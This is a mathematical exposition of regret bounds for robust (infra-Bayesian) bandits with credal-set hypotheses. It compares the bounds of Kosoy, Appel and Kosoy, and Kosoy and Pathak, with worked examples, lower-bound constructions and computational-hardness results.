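In an ordinary bandit, an accurate estimate of the outcomes also predicts the reward well. With credal sets, it may not. Suppose the true hypothesis says only that an arm pays at least 0.7. The arm always pays 0.8, but the estimate is 0.9. The estimate agrees perfectly with the true hypothesis, yet it overstates the reward in every round, and the learner may never find out why it earns less than expected. The regret bound therefore contains two kinds of estimation error. With β for the total squared distance from the true hypothesis and α for the total overestimate of the reward, each holding with probability at least 1 − δ,

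regret ≤ 2T·dec_ε + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

This result also applies to nonlinear classes. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and α and β grow more slowly than T^c for some c < 1, then the regret also grows more slowly than some power of T below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no learner can achieve such a rate. The upper and lower bounds can still be far apart. For a coefficient of order √ε, ignoring the complexity of estimation, the upper bound is of order T^(3/4) and the lower bound is about √T.

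### Estimation by a prediction market

To keep both errors small, Appel and Kosoy's estimator simulates a prediction market. It has one bettor for each hypothesis and a pessimist who bets that rewards will be lower than the market expects. At the start, the pessimist holds half of the wealth and the other bettors share the rest equally. (A further bettor with negligible wealth prevents division by zero.)

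In each round, the market sets its probabilities so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. These probabilities are the estimate P̂(x). A hypothesis's bettor wins or loses money only if P̂(x) lies outside its credal set. If the hypothesis is true, its bettor tends to profit, and by more the further P̂(x) is from the credal set.

We can turn this into a limit on β. Let g be the factor by which the true hypothesis's bettor multiplies its wealth in a round. The rules of the market ensure that the expected value of 1/g is at most 1 − h², which is at most e^(−h²). Because credal sets are convex, this holds for every distribution that nature may choose. So the product of all the factors e^(h²)/g has an expected value of at most 1, and it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. A bettor that starts with a share 1/(2|H|) of the wealth, where |H| is the number of hypotheses,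 can multiply it by at most 2|H|. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

β ≤ ln(2|H|/δ).

For a million hypotheses and δ = 0.01, the total squared distance is at most 19.1, regardless of the number of rounds. As in the finite-class bound, the bound depends on the number of hypotheses only through its logarithm. The other error, α, is at most of order √T, because if the market kept overstating the reward, the pessimist would end up with more than all the wealth, which is impossible.

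For an infinite class, the estimator uses a cover. Each hypothesis on the list gets slightly enlarged credal sets, which contain every distribution within a small distance of the original ones. Some enlarged hypothesis is then true whenever a hypothesis in the class is true. For the linear class, the covering number at distance ε is at most

(4(1/S + 1)·R·D_Z/ε² + 1)^(D_Z).

Its logarithm is D_Z times a slowly growing term, just as the metric entropy of a d-parameter class is d times such a term, so β is of order D_Z ln T.

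Appel and Kosoy also prove that the robust coefficient of the linear class is at most

16(1/S + 1)·R·√(D_W·D_Z)·ε·ln(1/ε)

for small ε. With ε of order √(D_Z ln T/T), the regret is

Õ(D_Z (S⁻¹ + 1) R √(D_W T)).

The coefficient and the estimation error each contribute a factor of √D_Z, just as the dimension appeared twice under the root for ordinary linear bandits. In that special case the bound is Õ(d√T), so its dependence on D_Z is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. If D_Z doubles, reaching the same average regret now takes about four times as many rounds, instead of 16 times.

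Appel and Kosoy assume finite sets of arms and outcomes, but the sizes of these sets don't appear in the bound. They quote Kosoy's earlier result with a factor of √D_W instead of D_W^(5/6), probably because her version for finitely many outcomes has a square root.

### A bound from the dimensions of arms and outcomes

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give a third bound, for a special case that a learner can solve in polynomial time. The arms x form a ball in d_X dimensions and the outcomes y a ball in d_D dimensions. The reward is linear in both. Each hypothesis consists of two matrices A and B and a vector c, and allows the expected outcomes that satisfy

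Ax + By + c = 0.

The class contains every hypothesis of this form that has a given number of conditions, allows at least one outcome at each arm, and is far enough from tangency, as measured by S.

The learner works with the combined vector w = (1, x, y), which has q = 1 + d_X + d_D coordinates, instead of keeping a set of hypotheses. Under the true hypothesis, all allowed pairs of an arm and an expected outcome lie in one linear subspace of this q-dimensional space. The learner only has to learn the directions that nature uses within that subspace.

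The learner plays a single arm throughout each block. After a block of n rounds with average vector w̄, it adds n·w̄w̄ᵀ to a matrix M, which starts as the identity. This makes p(x, y) = wᵀM⁻¹w small for combinations of arm and outcome similar to those it has seen. The learner scores an arm by the smallest value of r(x, y) + λp(x, y) over all outcomes y, where λ is √T rounded up. An outcome with a low reward counts against the arm only if it resembles past outcomes, so this is another form of optimism. The learner plays the arm with the highest score until n·p(x, ȳ) reaches 1, then starts a new block.

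The proof uses the determinant argument from the elliptical potential lemma. Each completed block at least doubles the determinant of M, while the trace stays below q + 3T, so there are at most q·log₂(1 + 3T/q) completed blocks. For a linear bandit with ten parameters and a million rounds, this bound is 215 blocks, whereas the bound in the proof for IUCB is about 6,800 cycles.

Each block adds regret of order √T, and a second term accounts for the noise in the averages. The expected regret is at most

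Õ((q + (1 + S⁻¹)²‖b‖² q d_D) √T) + O(C/T),

where b contains the outcome's coefficients in the reward after we rescale both balls to radius 1. Kosoy and Pathak first had an algorithm with blocks of equal length, whose regret is of order T^(2/3). By their account, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the rate to √T after they gave it their notes.

### Which dimension matters

The table leaves out logarithmic factors. The last column gives each bound for an ordinary linear bandit with d parameters, where the optimal rate is d√T.

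| Result | Dimensions in the bound | Regret bound | Ordinary linear bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Hypothesis space D_Z, conditions D_W | R S⁻¹ D_Z² D_W^(5/6) √T + D_Z² C | d²√T |
| Appel and Kosoy | Hypothesis space D_Z, conditions D_W | D_Z (S⁻¹ + 1) R √(D_W T) | d√T |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Arms d_X, outcomes d_D, with q = 1 + d_X + d_D | (q + (1 + S⁻¹)²‖b‖² q d_D) √T + C/T | d√T |

For the linear bandit in the last row, the arms form a ball in d dimensions and the outcome is just the reward, so d_X = d, d_D = 1 and q = d + 2. The dimensions of the arms and the hypotheses are therefore nearly equal, which makes the difference between the bounds hard to see.

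The difference shows when the outcomes have many dimensions. Let d_X and d_D both be 10, and let each hypothesis impose five conditions. Then q is 21, and writing down A, B and c takes 5 × 21 = 105 numbers, so D_Z is 105 and D_W is 5. If we ignore R, S and b, the factors in front of √T are about 42,000 for Kosoy's bound, 235 for Appel and Kosoy's, and 231 for Kosoy and Pathak's, which doesn't depend on the number of conditions.

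If the learner already knows everything about the hypothesis except one constant, D_Z falls to 2, and the first two bounds fall with it. Kosoy and Pathak's bound stays the same, because their class always contains every hypothesis of the given form. Their bound is still related to the dimension of the hypothesis class in a weaker sense. Writing down k independent conditions takes kq numbers. Since a hypothesis must allow some outcome at every arm, k can't exceed d_D, so the factor q·d_D in the bound is at least kq.

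Regret can also be finite when the hypothesis class has infinite dimension. Appel and Kosoy study problems in which each round consists of several steps, and a hypothesis assigns a credal set to every combination of step, state and action. The class of these hypotheses is infinite-dimensional, but each hypothesis has a simpler counterpart that makes a prediction about only one action in each state and step, in the form of a single linear inequality. The simpler hypothesis is true whenever the original is, and low regret for the simpler one implies low regret for the original. This gives a regret of Õ(l√(s³aT)) for l steps, s states and a actions.

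### A medical example

Kosoy illustrates her bound with a patient who has three possible symptoms, A, B and C. Each month, a doctor chooses the doses of several drugs and then observes which symptoms occur, so there are eight possible outcomes. The reward depends on the severity of the symptoms and on the costs and risks of the drugs.

Studies have shown how the probability of symptom A depends on the doses, except for one constant that differs between patients. The same is true of symptom C, but with a separate constant for each of the four combinations of A and B being present or absent, so there are five unknown constants in total. Symptom B is hard to predict and may depend on the patient's whole history, so the hypotheses don't specify its probability.

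Kosoy represents each of the five constants by a vector with two coordinates, one of which is 1, so D_Z is 10. Each constant gives one condition, so D_W is 5. She shows that S is 1 and R is at most 12. Kosoy and Pathak's bound doesn't apply, because the eight outcomes don't form a ball and the probabilities need not be linear in the doses.

A regret bound is informative only if it is below the largest possible regret. For rewards between −1 and 1, that is 2T. Without constants and logarithms, Kosoy's bound is

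12 × 100 × 5^(5/6) × √T + 200, or about 4,588√T + 200.

This bound falls below 2T only after about 5.3 million months. Because there are finitely many outcomes, we can replace D_W^(5/6) with √D_W, which reduces the time to 1.8 million months. Appel and Kosoy use rewards between 0 and 1, so the largest possible regret is T. Their bound is 10 × 2 × 12 × √(5T), or about 537√T, which falls below T after 288,000 months, or 24,000 years.

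These figures depend on the choice of coordinates. Using a single coordinate equal to 1 for all five constants, as in the traffic example, lowers D_Z to 6 and leaves R, S and D_W unchanged. Kosoy's bound, with the exponent 5/6, then becomes informative after about 680,000 months, and Appel and Kosoy's after about 104,000.

The omitted constants are large. Kosoy's thesis gives explicit constants in the bound for finitely many outcomes. With D_Z = 10 and the settings she proposes, that bound becomes informative after about 17 trillion months. These are upper bounds, so a doctor using such an algorithm might do well much sooner, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

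These long horizons come mainly from R, D_W and the term S⁻¹ + 1, rather than from the dimension. For an ordinary linear bandit with ten parameters and rewards between 0 and 1, the rate d√T falls below T after 100 rounds. Appel and Kosoy's bound for the patient takes 2,880 times as long, and those three quantities account for that whole factor.

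## What do the infra-Bayesian bounds need besides a low dimension?

Two of the quantities in the infra-Bayesian regret bounds, R and S, describe the geometry of the hypotheses. Kosoy proved in her thesis that both are necessary, because no learner can learn some low-dimensional classes at a reasonable rate when R is large or S is small. A low regret bound doesn't guarantee that a computer can find the right arm in a reasonable time.

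### Conditions that barely touch the outcome space

At each arm, a hypothesis puts linear equations on the expected outcome. The solutions form a flat set, such as a line or a plane, which usually extends beyond the outcome space. The hypothesis allows only the part inside. For any point p of the flat set that lies outside the outcome space, we can compare two distances:

(distance from p to the outcome space) / (distance from p to the allowed part).

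The sine of the flat set is the greatest lower bound of this ratio over all such points, and S is the smallest sine over all arms and hypotheses.

The learner can check only whether its average outcome roughly satisfies the equations. Suppose the average is at distance δ from the flat set, and let p be the nearest point of that set. The average lies in the outcome space, so p is at most δ from the outcome space and therefore at most δ/S from the allowed part. The average is then at most δ + δ/S = (S⁻¹ + 1)δ from an allowed outcome, which is why the factor S⁻¹ + 1 appears in the regret bounds.

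We can calculate the sine exactly if the outcome space is a disc of radius 1 and the flat set is a line at distance h from the centre. The part of the line inside the disc is a chord of half-length ρ = √(1 − h²). A point on the line at distance t > ρ from the middle of the chord is √(h² + t²) − 1 away from the disc and t − ρ away from the chord. The ratio simplifies to

(t + ρ) / (√(h² + t²) + 1),

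which falls towards ρ as the point approaches the disc. The sine is therefore √(1 − h²). It is 1 for a line through the centre, 0.8 for h = 0.6 and 0.14 for h = 0.99. For a tangent line it is zero.

With h = 0.6, an average outcome within 0.01 of the line is within 0.0225 of an allowed outcome. If the line is tangent to the disc, the only allowed outcome is the point where they touch, and an average within 0.01 of the line can be √(2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.14 from that point. To reduce this distance to 0.0225, the learner would have to estimate the average about 40 times as precisely, which takes about 1,560 times as many rounds. Kosoy and Pathak therefore exclude all hypotheses whose sine is below a chosen cutoff, although their learner doesn't need to know the cutoff.

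If there are finitely many possible outcomes, the outcome space is a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over those outcomes. Because a simplex has flat faces, the sine of a single flat set is never zero, but it can be small if the set crosses a face at a shallow angle. Kosoy gives several lower bounds on the sine. If a hypothesis allows a distribution in which every outcome has probability at least c, the sine is at least c. If a hypothesis fixes the probabilities of k logically independent events, meaning that every combination of them can occur, the sine is at least 1/k. If it fixes just one conditional probability, the sine is 1.

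The case of one event with a fixed probability has a short proof. Distances are sums of absolute differences between coordinates. The coordinates of a point on the flat set add up to 1. If the negative ones add up to −N, we have to raise them by N in total and lower the others by N to reach the simplex, so the distance is 2N. We can make these changes separately for the outcomes inside the event and those outside it, which keeps the event's probability fixed. The allowed part of the simplex is therefore no further away than the simplex itself.

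With two events, the changes can interfere with each other. Suppose symptom A has probability 0.5 and symptom B has probability 0.4, so the probability of both can be anything from 0 to 0.4. If we set that probability just outside this range, at 0.4 + s, only the probability of B without A is negative, at −s. This point is 2s from the simplex. It is 4s from the nearest allowed distribution, because we have to change the probabilities of all four combinations of symptoms by s. The sine is therefore 2s/4s = ½, exactly the limit for k = 2.

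### How unevenly the conditions respond

R is the length of the longest hypothesis vector, where Kosoy's measure of length reflects how strongly the conditions respond to the outcome. If each hypothesis imposes only one condition, we can write the condition as c·y = 0, where the coefficients c depend on the arm and the hypothesis. R is then the length of the longest c divided by the length of the shortest.

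Part of this ratio may come only from how the conditions are written. Multiplying an equation by a nonzero constant doesn't change its solutions, so we can rescale the conditions separately for each arm and each hypothesis. Kosoy proves that if the map from hypotheses to coefficients is invertible at every arm, a suitable rescaling reduces R to at most the largest condition number of these maps. A map's condition number is the most it stretches any vector divided by the least. If it is large, some differences between hypotheses affect the conditions at that arm much more than others do.

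In many classes R is small. It is at most 2 if each hypothesis fixes the whole expected outcome at every arm and this outcome depends linearly on the parameters. For a chain of n outcomes, each with its own conditions given the earlier ones, R is at most 2n times the largest R of any link. The patient has three symptoms and each link has an R of at most 2, so the figure of 12 is 2 × 3 × 2.

### Two dimensions and a large R

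Kosoy's lower bound for R uses a class with D_Z = 2, D_W = 1 and S = 1. Outcomes are points y in a disc, and the reward is minus the horizontal coordinate of y. A hypothesis θ is a unit vector close to the horizontal axis, and an arm x is a unit vector close to the vertical axis. The condition on the expected outcome is

(θ + λ(θ·x)x)·y = 0,

where λ is a large known number. The allowed outcomes form a chord through the centre of the disc.

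If x is exactly perpendicular to θ, the term with λ vanishes and the chord is nearly vertical. The horizontal coordinate is then small for every allowed outcome, so the arm guarantees a reward close to zero. But if x is a small angle φ away from perpendicular and λφ is large, the term with λ dominates. The chord is then nearly horizontal, and nature can choose an outcome with a much lower reward.

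Such an arm also reveals almost nothing about θ. The learner already knows x, and the arm's chord is perpendicular to x except for a tilt of about 1/(λφ). With T noisy observations, the learner can detect a tilt of about 1/√T, so it learns something only if φ is below about √T/λ. It therefore has to search through about λ/√T separate ranges of arms, and its regret is at least of order min(λ/√T, T).

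R is at most λ + 1 in this class. For λ = T^(3/2), the regret is of order T, so no bound that leaves out R can guarantee that the average regret falls to zero. In a bound of the form g(R)√T, g must grow at least like R^(1/3). The known upper bounds grow in proportion to R, so the correct power of R could be between 1/3 and 1. The proven constants are small. If the vectors lie within π/16 of their axes, the proven lower bound on regret is only about 12 for 10,000 rounds and λ = 1,000,000.

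### Equations and inequalities

The lower bound for S comes from hypotheses that are almost inequalities. We can see the difficulty in a variant of the noiseless model. An arm is a unit vector x in D dimensions, an outcome is a vector v of length at most 1, and the reward is x·v. A hypothesis is a unit vector u that allows every outcome with u·v ≤ ½. The best arm is −u, which guarantees a reward of at least −½.

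Whatever arm x the learner plays, nature can respond with the outcome −0.51x, which gives a reward of −0.51. The hypothesis rules this out only if u lies within about 11 degrees of −x, so the learner finds out only that u is not in that small region. In 11 dimensions, the region contains about one in 90 million of all directions. If u is random, the learner has only about a 1% chance in a million rounds of playing an arm whose region contains u, and it loses 0.01 in every round until it does. If the condition were the equation u·v = ½, each mistake would remove a dimension, and the learner would make at most 12 mistakes.

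The same argument gives the rate. If nature makes the learner lose ε per round, each outcome rules out an angle of about 2√ε around −x, which is a share of the directions of order ε^((D−1)/2). Nature can keep this up for T rounds if ε is of order T^(−2/(D−1)). The total regret is then of order

T^((D−3)/(D−1)).

For D = 11 this is T^0.8, so halving the average regret takes 32 times as many rounds instead of four times as many. The dimension appears in the exponent, as it did for Lipschitz functions, even though D numbers are enough to describe each hypothesis.

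Kosoy's theorem approximates this class with equations. It adds one outcome, which makes the outcome space a cone whose base is the ball of vectors v and whose tip is the new outcome. The condition fixes the tip's weight in the expected outcome at α(1 − 2u·v), where α is a small known number and v is now the average vector. This weight can't be negative, so u·v ≤ ½, as before. If α is large enough, the learner can measure u·v by counting how often the tip occurs. But if α = 1/T, nature can arrange for the tip to occur at most three times on average in T rounds, so the learner knows little more than that u·v ≤ ½.

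The theorem gives a regret of at least order e^(−3αT)·T^((D−3)/(D−1)). Setting α = 1/T makes the first factor a constant. In this class, R is 1 and, for small α, S is at least a constant times α. So for any fixed a below 1, a bound of the form c·T^a that leaves out S fails once D is large enough, even if c depends on D. If a bound of the form f(1/S)·√T covers all values of D, f must grow faster than (1/S)^b for every b below 1/2. The known upper bounds grow in proportion to 1/S.

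The linear class excludes exact inequalities by requiring credal sets to be affine. If two expected outcomes are allowed at an arm, so is every point of the outcome space on the straight line through them, including points beyond the two. In a noiseless problem, a learner that has seen some allowed outcomes at an arm can therefore infer that all their affine combinations in that space are allowed too. Nature can then produce an unexpected outcome only in a new direction, and there are only as many new directions as dimensions. If a credal set is convex but not affine, the learner can infer only that the points between those it has seen are allowed. If the set is a disc, for example, nature can choose one point on its edge after another, and none of them lies between the others.

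The restriction to affine sets excludes some simple hypotheses. If the learner observes only its reward, a linear condition on the expected reward either determines it or leaves it unconstrained, so the class doesn't include a hypothesis such as "this arm's expected reward is at least 0.7". Kosoy reports that simple bandits with hypotheses of this kind often have poor regret bounds, but does not give the argument.

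### Labels that a hypothesis leaves open

A related problem occurs in online classification when a hypothesis allows several labels for the same input. Kosoy and Pathak describe such models as close in spirit to robust bandits. In Kosoy's version, ambiguous online learning (2026), the learner may also answer with several labels. An answer is correct if it includes the actual label and no label that the true hypothesis forbids. The learner sees only the actual label, so it may never find out that its answer included a forbidden one.

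Kosoy proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the optimal number of mistakes over T rounds either stays bounded, grows like √T, or grows like T. Each case occurs for some class with a single parameter.

First, suppose that only one unknown sender can send spam, although it may also send legitimate mail. The learner answers "legitimate" until the first spam message arrives. That message identifies the sender and is the learner's only mistake.

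Suppose instead that one unknown sender never sends spam, and all the others may send either kind. Answering "either" for the reliable sender is then an undetected mistake. The learner can answer "either" for each sender's first √T messages and then switch to "legitimate" if none of them was spam. Once a sender has sent spam, the learner always answers "either" for that sender. It makes at most √T undetected mistakes with the reliable sender. Each other sender can cause at most one mistake, and only after √T legitimate messages, which at most √T senders can send. The total is at most 2√T, or 2,000 in a million rounds.

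No deterministic learner can do much better in this example. The adversary sends legitimate messages from one sender until the learner answers "legitimate", then makes that message spam and moves on to a new sender. If the learner answers "either" for √T messages in a row, that sender may be the reliable one, in which case all those answers were mistakes. Otherwise the learner makes a visible mistake at least once every √T rounds or so.

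The threshold filter is an example of the third kind. Each hypothesis allows only one label per message, so the problem is ordinary online learning, and the adversary can force a number of mistakes proportional to T.

### Finding the best arm in polynomial time

The regret bounds don't account for computing time. Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient if its running time is polynomial in T and in the size of the problem's description, and its regret is at most a polynomial in that size times T^c for some fixed c below 1. If the definition only required regret to grow more slowly than T, a learner could qualify by putting off an exponentially long calculation until so many rounds had passed that the running time counted as polynomial in T.

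Their learner for balls of arms and outcomes, with regret Õ(√T), is efficient in this sense. The hard step is choosing the arm x with the highest score at the start of each block, because the score is itself a minimum over all outcomes. Convex duality turns this minimum into a maximum over an additional vector z, so the learner can maximise over x and z together. The problem is still not concave, because it contains the product of x and z, and such problems can be very hard in general. But this one has only six quadratic constraints, whatever the dimension of the balls. Daniel Bienstock proved in 2016 that such problems can be solved approximately in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and one of them defines a bounded ellipsoid. An approximate solution is enough, because an error of 1/T in the score adds at most 1 to the total regret.

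A ball needs only one quadratic constraint, but a shape with flat faces needs a constraint for each face. Kosoy and Pathak show that this can make the problem NP-hard. An efficient solution would then give efficient solutions to every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

They prove it using the maximum cut problem. Given a network of nodes and connections, we have to divide the nodes into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the groups. To turn this into a bandit, let an arm assign a number x_i between −1 and 1 to each node, so that the arms form a cube. The outcome lies in a ball and has one coordinate for each connection plus one more, s, which is the reward. The hypothesis fixes the coordinate for the connection between nodes i and j at γ(x_i − x_j), where γ is a small number, and leaves s free. Since the outcome has length at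 most 1, the guaranteed reward of the arm is

−√(1 − γ² Σ(x_i − x_j)²),

where the sum runs over all connections.

The best arm is therefore the one with the largest sum. Moving one of the x_i to −1 or to 1 never lowers the sum if we choose the better of the two, so some best arm consists only of −1s and 1s. Such an arm divides the nodes into two groups, and each connection between the groups adds 4 to the sum, so finding the best arm means finding a maximum cut. For a triangle, Kosoy and Pathak's choice of γ is 1/12. The best arm separates one node from the other two, so the sum is 8 and the guaranteed reward is −0.972, compared with −1 if all nodes are in one group. If the arms formed a ball instead of a cube, maximising the same sum would be an easy eigenvector calculation.

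In this example, finding the best arm is hard even when the hypothesis is known, a problem called planning, and even though S is at least 0.87, so the conditions are not nearly tangent. Learning is at least as hard as planning, because an efficient learner could be used to plan. We would run the learner in a simulation, always answer with the worst outcome that the known hypothesis allows, and pick the arm it played in a random round. The learner's average regret would be small after polynomially many rounds, so this arm would be close to the best with probability at least 2/3.

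The table lists the cases that Kosoy and Pathak discuss. The reward is linear in all of them.

| Arms | Outcomes | Conditions | Efficient learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Ax + By + c = 0 | Yes, with regret Õ(√T) |
| Simplex | Ball | Ax + By + c = 0 | Yes, with regret Õ(√T) |
| General polytope | Ball | Ax + By + c = 0 | No, unless NP problems are easy |
| Ball | Simplex | Ax + By + c = 0 | No, unless NP problems are easy |
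| Ball | Ball | B may also depend on x | No, unless NP problems are easy |

A simplex of arms is easy because it has only one more corner than its dimension, and no other arm is better than a random choice among the corners, so a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits with finitely many arms is enough. A cube in n dimensions, by contrast, has 2^n corners, even though it has only 2n faces.

The last row concerns conditions that are trilinear, meaning linear separately in the arm, the hypothesis and the outcome. They are a special case of Kosoy's linear class, so the upper bounds of order √T apply to them. IUCB achieves such a bound, but it has to find the best arm for its optimistic hypothesis in every cycle. No efficient method can do this for all trilinear problems unless all NP problems can be solved efficiently. Such hardness results describe how the difficulty grows with the size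 of the problem, so they don't rule out solving a small problem by exhaustive search.

Even a fast planning method would not always be enough for efficient learning. Kosoy and Pathak construct another class in which planning is easy but learning is computationally hard. They leave open whether planning together with some set of natural subroutines would always be enough.

### Where bounds still count states

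In reinforcement learning, each action also affects the state in which the learner makes its next choice. Appel and Kosoy's regret bound for the robust version grows like √(s³a) for s states and a actions, and doesn't use a dimension. If 20 yes/no features describe a state, there are about a million states. Adding one more feature doubles s and multiplies the regret bound by 2.8, so keeping the bound on average regret the same takes eight times as many rounds. A bound based on a dimension might grow only with the number of features, as bounds for linear bandits do.

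Kosoy listed dimension-based bounds for reinforcement learning as an open direction in 2025. Yi Tian and colleagues had earlier given a regret bound for repeated games with states, which also depends on the number of actions and grows like T^(2/3).

The other gap Kosoy named concerns nonlinear classes. She suggested looking for a counterpart of the eluder dimension for them. Appel and Kosoy's decision-estimation coefficient applies to such classes, but it has to be worked out separately for each one.

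The definition of the eluder dimension doesn't apply directly to credal sets. In an ordinary bandit, if two hypotheses predict different expected rewards for an arm, playing that arm often enough shows that at least one of them is wrong. With credal sets, one hypothesis may guarantee a reward of at least 0.7 and another only at least 0.4. If the arm yields 0.8, the outcomes fit both hypotheses, however often the learner plays it.
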